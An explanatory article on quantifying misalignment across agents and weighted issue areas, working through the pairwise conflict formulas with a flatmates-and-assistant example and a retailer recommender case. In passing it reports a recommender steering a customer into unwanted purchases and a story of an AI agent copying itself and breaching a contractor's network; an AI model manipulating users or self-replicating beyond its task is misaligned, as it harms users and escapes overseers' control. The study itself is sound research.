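# Measuring misalignment among many agents across weighted issues

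## Agents, issue areas, goals and weights

Misalignment is conflict between the goals of two or more parties. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the word usually refers to conflict between an AI system and the people who use it or live with its effects. The "alignment problem" is the problem of making such systems act according to human intentions or values. But people's goals also conflict with one another, and a system that many people share cannot satisfy all of them. A small body of work therefore treats misalignment as a property of a group that includes both people and AI systems, and tries to measure it. The measures are calculated for each issue, with more weight given to the issues that the parties care about more, and the results are combined over the group.

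### Aligned with whom, and on what

To say whether an AI is aligned, one must specify with whom and on what issues. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Facebook's social network AI. Operatives of the Russian propaganda outfit Internet Research Agency may have benefited a good deal from the AI and could fairly consider themselves aligned with it. Facebook's employees and shareholders are largely aligned with it on the company's value, but some of them may find that it harms their well-being as users. In the United States, critics on the right would call it misaligned because it subverts free speech, and critics on the left because it amplifies disinformation.

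The philosopher LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches much the same view from economics, where a "principal" is someone who delegates a task to another party. A system can serve one principal well and another badly, so alignment is "always relative and always partial". LaCroix also argues that it does not help to say a system should be aligned "with humanity". The more people one includes, the fewer preferences they all share, until only abstractions such as justice or welfare remain, and these are too coarse to determine what a system should do.

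The "on what" half of the question matters because agreement varies so much between issues. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports open controversy over guardrails (limits on what an AI system will do) and over how human-like a system should seem. People appear to agree, however, on truthfulness. A system could therefore match nearly everyone's stated wishes on one issue while dividing the same people on another.

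### Three agents in one flat

An invented example introduces the terms. Two flatmates, Mira and Jonas, share a home assistant that controls the heating and answers spoken requests. Mira studies in the living room in the evening and wants it at 22 degrees. Jonas wants it at 18 to keep the bill down. The assistant's factory settings prioritise comfort, so it heats the room to 22. The flatmates also disagree about privacy, because Mira wants the assistant to delete its voice recordings at once and Jonas wants it to keep them so that it can learn his routines. Under the factory settings, the assistant keeps the recordings.

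Such disputes are ordinary. For *You, Me, and IoT*, Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people and surveyed another 508 in shared American homes with internet-connected devices. Sources of conflict included unwanted monitoring and differences in household members' preferences or knowledge about a device's functions and privacy. In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) built a system to reconcile several users' wishes and tested it on scenarios that included a smart home whose occupants disagree about warmth and cost. In each scenario, 60 rules about the schedules and preferences of three imaginary users produced 12 conflicts.

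An **agent** is any party with goals whose agreement someone wants to measure. Mira, Jonas and the assistant are agents, and the assistant's manufacturer could be one too, since organisations can be agents. Whoever does the measuring has to decide which agents to include. Adding the manufacturer to the population will change the result for privacy, even though nothing in the flat has changed. Saying that an AI system has a goal need not imply that it has an inner life, since "goal" can mean the outcome that the system's settings or training steer it towards.

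An **issue area** is a set of related questions on which agents hold goals. Here the areas are heating and privacy. Kierans and colleagues call it a "problem area" and build it from statements about the world that can be true or false at a given moment, such as whether the room is at 22 degrees. They acknowledge that it is easy to group these statements intuitively but difficult to do so rigorously. This is a weakness, because someone could equally divide heating into comfort and cost, and a measure that averages over areas may then produce a different result.

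A **goal** is what an agent wants in one issue area. Kierans and colleagues allow each agent at most one goal per area, and they treat an agent without a goal as conflicting with nobody. But people can want incompatible things at once. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a person who would enjoy a cookie but is trying to eat less sugar, and they handle it by splitting the area in two, one for sugar and one for the pleasure of eating. They suspect that such a split is always possible but leave testing this to later work.

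The **conflict value** of a pair of goals is a number from 0, when they are fully compatible, to 1, when they are mutually exclusive. Goals can differ without conflicting much. In a shopping example, Kierans and colleagues assign only 0.1 to a grocery customer's wish for convenience at a low price and the retailer's wish for higher profits. In the flat, keeping the recordings and deleting them at once are mutually exclusive, so the conflict value is 1. The two temperature goals conflict less, because at 20 degrees each flatmate would get part of what he or she wants. A value of 0.5 seems reasonable, though it is a judgment and another observer might choose 0.3 or 0.7. The value is the same in both directions, so Mira's goal conflicts with Jonas's as much as his does with hers.

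A **weight** is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an agent cares about an issue area. Each agent has its own weight for each area, and an agent's weights need not add up to 1, so it can give every area a high weight. An AI system's weights have to be based on something other than feelings. In a self-driving car example, Kierans and colleagues took the car's weights from the penalties that a driving simulator imposes for collisions and traffic violations.

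| Agent | Goal on heating | Weight | Goal on privacy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 22 degrees in the evening | 0.3 | Delete recordings at once | 0.9 |
| Jonas | 18 degrees, for a lower bill | 0.4 | Keep recordings | 0.2 |
| Assistant | 22 degrees in the evening | 0.5 | Keep recordings | 0.5 |

With these invented weights, the assistant gives Mira what she wants on the issue she cares about less and works against her on the one she cares about most. Jonas gets what he wants on the recordings, which hardly matter to him.

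### From a verdict to a single number

People can describe the state of this flat in four ways, each keeping a different amount of the table's detail.

The simplest measure is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the assistant is aligned. The verdict depends on where one draws the line. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses one definition on which a system's goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By that standard, a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, and so would a system that aimed to disempower humanity. In the flat, Jonas could call the assistant misaligned because of four degrees and Mira could call it misaligned because of the recordings, and the verdict would not show which complaint was more serious.

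A score for one pair of agents in one issue area is much more informative because it shows both who is in conflict and over what. It is the conflict value of the two goals, scaled by how much both agents care about the area. For Mira and the assistant, it is zero on heating and high on privacy. The drawback is the number of scores, since three agents make three pairs in each area but a thousand agents make almost half a million.

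The area score combines all those pairs into one number for the population, which is roughly the weighted conflict to expect between two agents picked at random. On privacy, Mira is opposed to both of the others. The area score shows a good deal of conflict in the flat, but not who is opposed to whom. If Mira and Jonas exchanged goals and weights, the score would not change.

Finally, the overall score is the average of the area scores. It is the most convenient of the four to report, but also the easiest to misread. A sharp conflict over recordings and a mild one over heating average to a score in between. If somebody then adds lighting and music, which nobody in the flat disagrees about, the overall score falls even though Mira's grievance is as serious as before. The main question about any such measure is therefore when its single number hides an important conflict.

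### Where the idea came from

The immediate prompt for this work was a remark in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch and Krueger (2020) asked where to draw the threshold between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" for AI systems powerful enough to transform the Earth in ways that humanity could not stop. For their own purposes, they drew it at human survival, counting a system as misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which humans cannot live. That threshold is sensible for a study of extinction but of no use for a home assistant. They also expressly set aside the difficulty of defining alignment with something as divided as humanity.

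The mathematics came from research on public controversy. In *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (2017), Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan objected that computer scientists treated controversy as a fixed property of a topic. They proposed asking whether a topic is controversial to a particular group, and they defined contention as the chance that two randomly chosen members of that group hold conflicting stances. Contention alone could not distinguish the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, in which 51.9% voted to leave, from "The Dress", a photograph of a garment that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold. Both split the public sharply, but only the referendum had lasting consequences. Jang and colleagues therefore added importance as a separate dimension, modelled as the share of the population that the topic affects. They tried the model on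 polls, Twitter and Wikipedia.

Dori-Hacohen then applied the idea to AI with two colleagues. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a workshop talk on 28 February 2022, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) replaced stances with goals and topics with problem areas, and included AI systems in the population. They mentioned importance only as future work. Later that year, they wrote up the model under the same title for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper's examples include a couple who fight over money but agree on how to raise their children, and a child who asks Amazon's Alexa for the song "Baby Shark" while a parent wants to hear anything else. A 2023 workshop version still had no weights.

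The full paper, for which Avijit Ghosh joined the other three, added weights. AAAI, a major AI conference, published it in its proceedings in April 2025 as Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. Its method, here called the pairwise conflict model, averages weighted conflict over all pairs of agents. It gives each agent its own weight for a topic, whereas the 2017 model by Jang and colleagues used one figure for the topic's importance to a whole population. The newer model can therefore reflect that Mira minds about the recordings and Jonas barely does. It takes up the problem that Critch and Krueger had set aside, but it only partly answers their question about the threshold. It gives a score on a scale instead of setting a cutoff, so somebody still has to decide how high a score is too high.

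### What could show that a measure works

Different kinds of evidence about such measures can establish different things. Mathematical proofs show what follows from a formula, such as which division of a population produces the highest score, or whether two very different populations can receive the same score. A proof can show for certain that a measure has a blind spot, but not that the numbers entered into the formula are right.

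In a simulation, researchers choose the goals, conflict values and weights themselves and observe how the score changes. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, Kierans explains that misalignment in the team's simulations peaked when goals were evenly distributed among the agents and dropped when most agents shared a goal. This suggests that the arithmetic works as intended, but because the researchers set the level of conflict themselves, it doesn't show whether agents with a high score get on badly in practice. Experiments in which people or AI systems bargain, vote or work together are a harder test of the score, because what the agents do can contradict it.

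Surveys provide data on what people want and how much they care about it, but they can mislead when one word covers several goals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes truthfulness as such a value, since nearly everyone seems to want it but people differ on what makes something true. A survey that recorded only the word would miss these differences and give a conflict value of 0. Kierans says that learning the goals of AI systems is much harder than collecting human values, because the workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are so opaque.

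Observed conflict, in votes, disputes or wars, is the only evidence of whether a high score corresponds to real trouble between people. This evidence needs careful interpretation because open conflict depends on more than goals and weights. Kierans and colleagues state that their model leaves out power relations between agents and represents goals at a single moment. If Jonas owned the flat and Mira rented a room from him, she might never bring up the recordings, and her silence would be poor evidence that they agreed.

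## How the pairwise conflict score is computed

The pairwise conflict model starts with a table like the one for the flat, which gives each agent a goal and a weight in each issue area, and adds a conflict value for every pair of goals. Kierans and colleagues use these numbers to calculate the expected conflict between two different agents picked at random. The calculation takes only multiplication, square roots and averages, but choosing the input values is much harder.

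### One pair of agents in one issue area

Suppose the two agents are Mira and the assistant, and the issue area is privacy, where their goals have a conflict value of 1. Without weights, the calculation for this pair would stop there. With weights, one multiplies the conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which is the square root of their product:

pair score = c(g₁, g₂) × √(w₁ × w₂)

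Here g₁ and g₂ are the two agents' goals in the area, c is the conflict value of those goals, and w₁ and w₂ are the agents' weights for the area. Mira's weight for privacy is 0.9 and the assistant's is 0.5, so their pair score is 1 × √0.45, or 0.671. Jonas's weight is 0.2, so his pair score with Mira is 1 × √0.18, or 0.424. Jonas and the assistant have the same goal, so c is 0 by definition and their pair score is 0 whatever their weights.

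Kierans and colleagues treat an agent with a weight of 0 as equivalent to one with no goal, which conflicts with nobody. The geometric mean also fits this rule, because a weight of 0 makes the pair score 0. With an ordinary average, if Jonas stopped caring about the recordings, the average of his weight and Mira's would still be 0.45, and the pair would show a moderate conflict over something in which he had no stake. In the simulations, the score for an area with two opposed goals fell to zero once the holders of one goal stopped caring. Kierans and colleagues consider this realistic for issues that do not matter to some agents.

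Multiplying the two weights without taking the square root would pass the same test, but it would shrink combined weights between 0 and 1. Two agents who each have a weight of 0.5 would get a combined weight of 0.25 instead of the geometric mean's 0.5. The geometric mean is also closer to the smaller weight than an ordinary average is (0.42 for Mira and Jonas, against 0.55), so a pair scores high only if both agents care. Requiring both to care is debatable when one agent can harm another without caring about the issue.

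### From pairs to areas, and from areas to the whole

The area score is the average of the pair scores over all pairs of different agents. In a population of n agents, there are n ways to draw the first agent and n − 1 ways to draw another, which makes n(n − 1) possible draws. The formula is:

area score = [ Σ c(gᵢ, gⱼ) × √(wᵢ × wⱼ) ] ÷ [ n(n − 1) ], summing over all i ≠ j

The pairwise conflict score is the sum of the pair scores for every possible draw, divided by the number of draws. Each pair is drawn twice, for example as Mira then Jonas and as Jonas then Mira. It therefore counts twice in both the sum and the number of draws, so the result is the ordinary average over pairs. For privacy in the flat, the average of 0.671, 0.424 and 0 is 0.365. The same calculation for heating gives 0.132, taking the conflict value between 18 and 22 degrees as 0.5.

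The overall score is the plain mean of the area scores. With m issue areas, the formula is:

overall score = (area score 1 + area score 2 + … + area score m) ÷ m

The flat's overall score is therefore about 0.25. One can think of it as the result of picking an issue area at random, with equal chances, and then two agents.

### The shopping case

Kierans and colleagues work through a case with three agents: a customer, a large retailer that sells online and in stores, and an AI recommender system that suggests products on the retailer's behalf. The case has two issue areas. In the first, the customer orders groceries on the retailer's app for collection. The recommender saves the customer time by suggesting familiar items and meal combinations, and everyone is reasonably content. In the second, the recommender leads the same customer, late at night, to buy clearance holiday goods the customer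 does not need. The customer feels guilty and returns them for a refund, so the retailer does not gain much either.

For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer wants higher net profits (0.9), and the recommender's goal is to maximise the value of the basket at checkout (1.0). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6) and the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7). The recommender's goal and weight stay the same. Kierans and colleagues assign a conflict value of 0.1 to every pair of grocery goals. The values for household goods vary much more, and the highest is 0.9, between the customer and the recommender.

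| Issue area | Pair | Conflict value | Geometric mean of weights | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Customer and retailer | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.849 | 0.085 |
| Groceries | Customer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Groceries | Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.949 | 0.095 |
| Household goods | Customer and retailer | 0.5 | √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.648 | 0.324 |
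| Household goods | Customer and recommender | 0.9 | √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.775 | 0.697 |
| Household goods | Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.837 | 0.251 |

The three grocery scores add up to 0.269, and dividing by three gives an area score of 0.09. The household scores add up to 1.272, which gives 0.42. The mean of the two area scores is 0.26.

The formula printed by Kierans and colleagues divides by n(n − 1), which is 6 for three agents, but the accompanying tables of conflict values list each pair only once. Adding three pair scores and dividing by 6 gives 0.04, 0.21 and 0.13, half of the published 0.09, 0.42 and 0.26. The sum has to run over ordered pairs, counting each pair twice, so that it has six terms. A preprint version divides by n² instead, which is 9, and reports the same scores, although that formula gives 0.06, 0.28 and 0.17. The published scores are right for the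 model as this section describes it.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that the result matches their intuition, since the three agents are much better aligned on groceries than on household goods. This is a modest test, because the same people chose the conflict values and the weights. The customer and the recommender account for 55% of the household total, so the household score depends heavily on the 0.9 assigned to their conflict. If another observer judged that conflict to be 0.7, the household score would drop to 0.37 and the overall score to 0.23. Household goods would still score higher than groceries after that change and many larger ones, which suggests that the comparison between areas is more reliable here than the scores themselves.

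### Why a plain mean, and why weights need not add up to 1

Groceries and household goods count equally in the overall score. Kierans and colleagues accept that some issues matter more than others, but observe that the importance of an issue area varies from agent to agent, so they include it in each agent's own weights. Weighting the areas again when averaging them would count importance twice, and somebody would have to decide how much each area matters to the population as a whole.

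A plain mean also keeps the overall score from rising just because there are more areas. If two agents conflict to the same degree in each of five areas, their overall score equals their score in any one area, while a sum would be five times as high.

Kierans and colleagues tried giving each agent a total weight of 1 to divide among the areas. They found the results unintuitive, because the scores depended more on the number of areas than on what the agents prioritised. Suppose two agents are in total conflict in every area and care equally about all of them. With one area, each agent gives it a weight of 1 and the overall score is 1. With two areas, each weight falls to 0.5, and so does the score. With ten areas, the score is 0.1, even though the agents still disagree about everything.

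The shopping case would change in the same way. The customer's weights of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, and the recommender's add up to 2. Scaling each agent's weights to total 1 would lower the overall score from 0.26 to 0.16 without any change in what the agents want. The drawback of leaving weights unscaled is that a given weight has to mean the same thing for every agent. An agent that gives every issue a weight of 1 adds more to the score than one that gives every issue 0.5, even if it doesn't care twice as much.

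### When goals exclude one another

The formula becomes simpler when every goal in an area rules out every other and all weights are 1. Each pair of agents then scores either 1 or 0, and it is enough to know how many agents hold each goal. If n₁ agents hold one goal and n₂ hold another, there are n₁ × n₂ pairs in conflict, or 2 × n₁ × n₂ ordered draws. Adding these up for every pair of goals gives:

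area score = [ Σ 2 × n_g × n_h ] ÷ [ n(n − 1) ], summing over each pair of different goals g and h

Agents without a goal add nothing to the sum but still count toward n in the denominator. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 want a rule, 40 oppose it and 20 have no view. The score is 3,200 ÷ 9,900, or 0.32, whereas an even split of all 100 would score 0.51. This treatment of missing goals comes from the earlier work on controversy, where *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) counted "no answer" in opinion polls as the absence of a stance.

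For a given number of agents and goals, the score is highest when the same number of agents hold each goal. For example, two groups of 7 and 3 agents with different goals form 7 × 3 = 21 conflicting pairs. If one agent moves from the larger group to the smaller, they form 6 × 4 = 24. The number keeps rising until the groups are equal. Conflicts with any third group stay the same, because the two groups still contain ten agents in total.

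Now let k goals be equally common, so that n/k agents hold each one. Every agent conflicts with everyone outside its own group, which is n − n/k of the other n − 1 agents. The score is therefore:

(n − n/k) ÷ (n − 1) = (k − 1)/k × n/(n − 1)

As the population grows, n/(n − 1) approaches 1 and the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. In a large, evenly divided population, the chance that a second agent shares the first one's goal is 1/k, so the chance that it holds a different goal is 1 − 1/k, or (k − 1)/k.

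When n agents are split evenly among k camps, their score is (k − 1)/k multiplied by n/(n − 1). The second fraction is always greater than 1, so the score starts above (k − 1)/k and falls towards it as n grows. Kierans and colleagues present (k − 1)/k as an upper bound that the score approaches but never reaches, which is wrong, most noticeably for small populations. With two camps the limit is 0.5, but two opposed agents score 1 because they form the only pair, and four agents split two and two score 0.67 because 4 of their 6 pairs conflict.

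| Number of goals | One agent per goal | 12 agents | 120 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.750 |

The mistake seems to be a leftover from the parent model. Jang and colleagues drew two people with replacement, so the same person could be drawn twice. With two opposed people, this happens in two of the four equally likely draws, which leaves a score of 0.5. The maximum under that procedure is (k − 1)/k. Jang and colleagues noted that drawing without replacement would make little difference except in extremely small populations. The 2022 workshop paper by Kierans and colleagues kept the procedure and even suggested that a score that could never reach 1 might be "a feature rather than a bug". For the AAAI paper, they switched to drawing two different agents but kept the old bound.

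The simulations that Kierans and colleagues cite in support of the bound were unlikely to expose the problem. Some assigned goals at random, and when each agent is equally likely to get any of k goals, the expected score is exactly (k − 1)/k for any population size. Another divided the agents evenly but used 1,000 of them, so the score exceeded the bound by only a tenth of a percent.

None of this matters for a survey of thousands of people, but it does for a household or the shop, where there are only three agents. Kierans and colleagues advise reading a score close to (k − 1)/k as high misalignment, which is 0.67 for three goals. The household score of 0.42 is nearly two-thirds of that, but the true maximum for three agents with three goals is 1. If all the household conflicts were total, the score would be 0.75 even with the current weights.

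For mutually exclusive goals in a large population, the formula simplifies to 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²), where each p is the share of agents who hold a particular goal, assuming every agent holds one. Each squared term is the chance that two agents drawn at random both hold that goal, so the full expression gives the chance that they disagree. Kierans and colleagues point out that this is the Gini impurity, which machine-learning researchers use to measure how mixed a set of items is.

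Scores from areas with different numbers of goals are hard to compare because the maximum score depends on the number of goals. In a large population, the maximum is 0.5 with two goals and 0.8 with five. Jang and colleagues divided every score by (k − 1)/k so that 1 always meant the greatest possible contention. The votes in the 2016 British referendum give 2 × 0.519 × 0.481, or 0.499, which Jang and colleagues reported as 1.00 after the division. The AAAI version of the pairwise conflict model doesn't divide scores this way, so the same electorate would score 0.50.

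### Why the weighted score is not a probability

Kierans and colleagues write all their scores as probabilities. This is defensible for the unweighted score, because they define the conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible. If a conflict value of 0.1 means that two goals are incompatible one time in ten, then the unweighted area score is the probability that two agents drawn at random will conflict.

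That reading does not suit every case. The 0.5 for heating in the flat described a partial clash, not an even chance that the two flatmates wanted entirely incompatible things. In the preprint, Kierans and colleagues called the conflict value a measure of incompatibility and the result an expected conflict, meaning the average degree of conflict over many random draws. This reading fits the examples better, and it gives the same number as the first when all conflict values are 0 or 1.

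The weighted score is an average of conflict multiplied by importance, or an expected weighted conflict, not the probability of a conflict. Two agents with mutually exclusive goals and weights of 0.25 each are certain to conflict, yet their score is only 0.25. Two agents with a conflict value of 0.25 and weights of 1 get the same score, although their goals are mostly compatible. An overall score of 0.26 for the shop therefore does not mean that two of the agents will conflict 26% of the time, and subtracting it from 1 does not give the probability that they will get on.

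It is safer to use the weighted scores for comparisons, for instance between two areas with the same agents or between two designs of the same recommender, than to read them as probabilities. Reading them as probabilities would require assuming that each agent acts on its goal with a chance equal to the square root of its weight, independently of the others. The pair score would then be the chance that two goals conflict and that both agents act on them. But an agent with a weight of 0.25 would have to act half the time, and nothing in the model's definition of a weight supports that.

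### What the model assumes

The table allows each agent only one goal per area, and in the shopping case this limit decides the result. A customer who buys clearance goods late at night presumably wants them at that moment and regrets it later, but Kierans and colleagues record only the wish to avoid impulse buying. If they had recorded the wish for a bargain and treated it as compatible with the other agents' goals, the household score would have been 0.08. The earlier model of contention allowed a person to hold conflicting stances at once, but Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found that version very hard to estimate and restricted each person to one stance in their calculations.

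The table also shows conflict at only one moment. A measurement of the customer at midnight could differ a great deal from one taken the next morning. Kierans and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement over time, which would show whether conflict was growing, though not why.

The score also depends on assumptions about the pairs. Conflict is symmetric, so the 0.9 between the customer and the recommender does not show which of them loses more when the other gets its way. The customer ends up with wasted money and a trip to return the goods, while the recommender at worst misses a sale. The score also leaves out power relations, although the recommender decides what the customer sees and the customer has no comparable influence in return. Every pair is equally likely to be selected, however often the two agents deal with each other. A customer may meet the recommender every day and never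 speak to anyone at the retailer, but both pairs count equally. For the same reason, adding more customers would change the score even if each one's experience stayed the same.

The model does not count gains from compatible goals. A conflict value cannot fall below 0, so two agents who help each other get the same pair score as two who have nothing to do with each other. In the grocery scenario, the recommender saves the customer time, but the formula includes only their slight conflict of 0.1. Determining whether the customer is better off with the recommender would require a different kind of measure. Kierans and colleagues also leave out whether an agent's actions help or harm the agent itself.

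Finally, averaging over areas works best when the areas are separate, but they often overlap. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a driver at a stop sign. Stopping obeys the law, lowers the risk of a collision and makes the driver predictable to others, and any of these could be an issue area. A driver who rolls slowly through the sign breaks the law but remains fairly predictable, while one who speeds through fails on all three. A single disagreement about stopping can therefore enter the overall score three times if an observer lists all three areas, but only once if the observer lists just traffic law.

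## Populations of people and AI systems, and partial agreement

The area score treats all pairs of agents alike, whether they are two people, two AI systems, or one of each. In a mixed population, it helps to score the three kinds of pair separately, because adding or removing AI systems can change the area score a lot without changing how much any person agrees with any AI system.

### Three kinds of pair

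Suppose a population has h people and a AI systems, so that n = h + a. The area score is then:

area score = [h(h − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)] × PP + [a(a − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)] × AA + [2ha ÷ n(n − 1)] × PA

PP is the average pair score over pairs of people, AA over pairs of AI systems, and PA over pairs of one person and one AI system. The fractions in square brackets are the shares of each kind of pair and add up to 1.

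On privacy in the flat, Mira and Jonas are the only pair of people, and their score is 0.424. There is only one AI, so there are no AI pairs. The assistant's pair scores are 0.671 with Mira and 0 with Jonas, an average of 0.335. One of the three pairs consists of two people and the other two include the assistant, so the area score is 1/3 × 0.424 + 2/3 × 0.335, or 0.365 as before. The flatmates conflict more with each other than they do, on average, with the assistant.

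Statisticians have long used the same split. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, considered the average difference between two individuals drawn at random from a mixture of two populations. If people make up a share p of a large population, this average is p² × PP + (1 − p)² × AA + 2p(1 − p) × PA. Rao measured how far apart the two populations are by subtracting the average of the two within-group figures from the between-group figure, which here gives PA − (PP + AA)/2.

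That subtraction matters when people disagree among themselves. Suppose a question divides a large public evenly and every AI system takes the same side. PA is 0.5, but PP is also 0.5, so a person disagrees with a random member of the public as often as with an AI system. Rao's measure is 0.25 in this case, and would be 1 if the whole public opposed the AI systems.

### How headcount changes the score

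Suppose that 1,000 people share one goal, every AI system holds a goal incompatible with it, and all weights are 1. Conflict occurs only between a person and an AI system, so the area score equals the share of pairs that contain one of each.

| AI systems | Pairs of people | Pairs of AI systems | Mixed pairs | Area score | Person–AI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 1 |
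| 100 | 82.6% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 0.165 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 82.6% | 16.5% | 0.165 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 1 |

The misalignment score is highest when there are equal numbers of people and AI systems. Beyond that point, each new copy of the AI lowers the score, because the copies agree with one another and their agreement dominates it. The score falls even though a million hostile copies are no better for the people than a thousand.

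Kierans and colleagues found this peak in their self-driving car example, where they simulated 1,000 agents in varying mixtures of cars and pedestrians. They weighted collisions with pedestrians at 0.50 for cars and 0.99 for pedestrians. A car and a pedestrian in full conflict would therefore have a pair score of 0.70 in any mixture, but the area score would be 0.35 with 500 of each and 0.001 with one car and 999 pedestrians.

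A single agent, however powerful, can add at most 2/n to the area score, because it belongs to only 2/n of the pairs in a population of n. An AI that ran the electricity grid of a country of ten million people against everyone's wishes would add about 0.0000002. Critch and Krueger's question about the threshold for misalignment concerned systems powerful enough to transform the Earth, and there might be only one of those.

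Adding identical copies of an assistant can also make a product look better. If Mira and Jonas buy a second assistant with the same settings, the privacy score drops from 0.365 to 0.294, although two devices now keep Mira's recordings. The person–AI part of the score stays at 0.335.

Real headcounts can be just as misleading. Roytburg reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (2026) that Moltbook, a social media platform, advertised 1.5 million autonomous AI agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. The platform could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. If we count all the registered agents and their owners, about 2% of pairs contain one person and one agent, compared with 50% if we count only one agent per owner.

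One could correct for power or numbers by drawing some agents more often than others. Kierans and colleagues mention this option and that of artificially scaling up part of the population, but they recommend neither, because they see the model's practical value in aligning AI more fairly. This is a good reason when the population is all people, since drawing influential people more often would make their conflicts count for more than everyone else's. In a mixed population, however, giving every agent an equal chance of being drawn does not treat people equally, because anyone who can launch more copies of an AI system can change the score. Reporting the three parts separately, with the headcounts, avoids this problem without drawing any agent more often. It still does not measure power, because the person–AI part would be 1 whether the hostile system was a toy or a power grid.

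### Whether copies are one agent or many

Another possible remedy is to count all the copies of a model as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses how the law should count AI agents. In its opening story, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and something in the resulting swarm breaks into a defence contractor's network. The paper argues that whether the copies count as one agent or many should depend on the copies' goals.

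They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

Merging copies changes the distortion in the area score but doesn't remove it. Merging the thousand copies in the table would reduce the score from 0.50 to 0.002. Also merging the 1,000 people, because they share a goal, would leave only two agents and raise the score to 1. Arbel and colleagues have a reason not to merge people, since many goals are "indexical", meaning they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it.

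AI copies can have indexical goals too. Two copies of one assistant, one bargaining for Mira and the other for Jonas, might both have the goal "get my user the best deal" and work against each other. Because identical goals count as free of conflict, an observer would have to state them as outcomes, such as "Mira pays less" and "Jonas pays less", to capture the conflict.

It is also unclear what counts as a copy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what the individual AI is. They include the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and a "thread", the series of instances that carry on one conversation. A popular chatbot could therefore count as one individual or many millions.

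Agreement among copies of a model is easier to test. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable but mutually exclusive recommendations. They gave every case to each of 12 language models ten times and to each of 25 physicians once. For 11 of the models, all ten answers were the same in the median case. The physicians' median case had an entropy (a measure of how divided they were) of 0.855 out of 1, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. If one treats the recommendations as goals with a weight of 1, the physicians' misalignment score for such a case is 0.42, and the score among runs of a typical model is 0.

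If the model always agreed with the 18, the person–AI part would be 7/25, or 0.28. The average physician would then conflict less with the model than with other physicians, although the seven in the minority would conflict with every copy of it. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model deployed without checks would amplify its own values across many patients. As the number of copies grew, the area score would eventually fall towards 0.

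Copies do not always act alike, however. In the clinical study, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, but was less consistent in the rest. The copies may still have had the same goals, since one goal can lead to several decisions. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models handle returns under Amazon's policy, which includes ambiguous terms such as "unused", with seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a replacement and a refusal. Runs of the same model agreed with one another more than runs of different models did, which suggests that each model interprets the policy in its own way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), instances of a model tended to have similar beliefs, so one instance's answers helped to predict another's, but separate reasoning about the same case could lead them to different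 views. Measuring the AI–AI part is therefore safer than assuming that it is 0.

### Four kinds of partial agreement

"Partial agreement" can mean that goals are partly compatible, that agents agree only in some areas, that only some members of a group agree, or that some members have no goal. Four people in a shared house could get the same score in any of these situations. All weights in this table are 1.

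| Kind of partial agreement | What the four people want | Conflict among the six pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly compatible goals | Four different heating schedules, each half compatible with every other | Six pairs at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement in some areas only | Four mutually exclusive uses of the spare room, but the same heating | Six pairs at 1 in one area, none in the other | 0.5 overall |
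| Agreement among some members only | Three want recordings deleted, one wants them kept | Three pairs at 1, three at 0 | 0.5 |
| No goal | Three want mutually exclusive uses of the spare room, one does not mind | Three pairs at 1, three at 0 | 0.5 |

So a group in which every pair is half in conflict scores the same as one in which half the pairs are in full conflict, though the two are very different in practice. The housemates can bargain towards a heating schedule that roughly suits everyone, but there is no halfway point on the recordings, so whoever loses that dispute loses completely.

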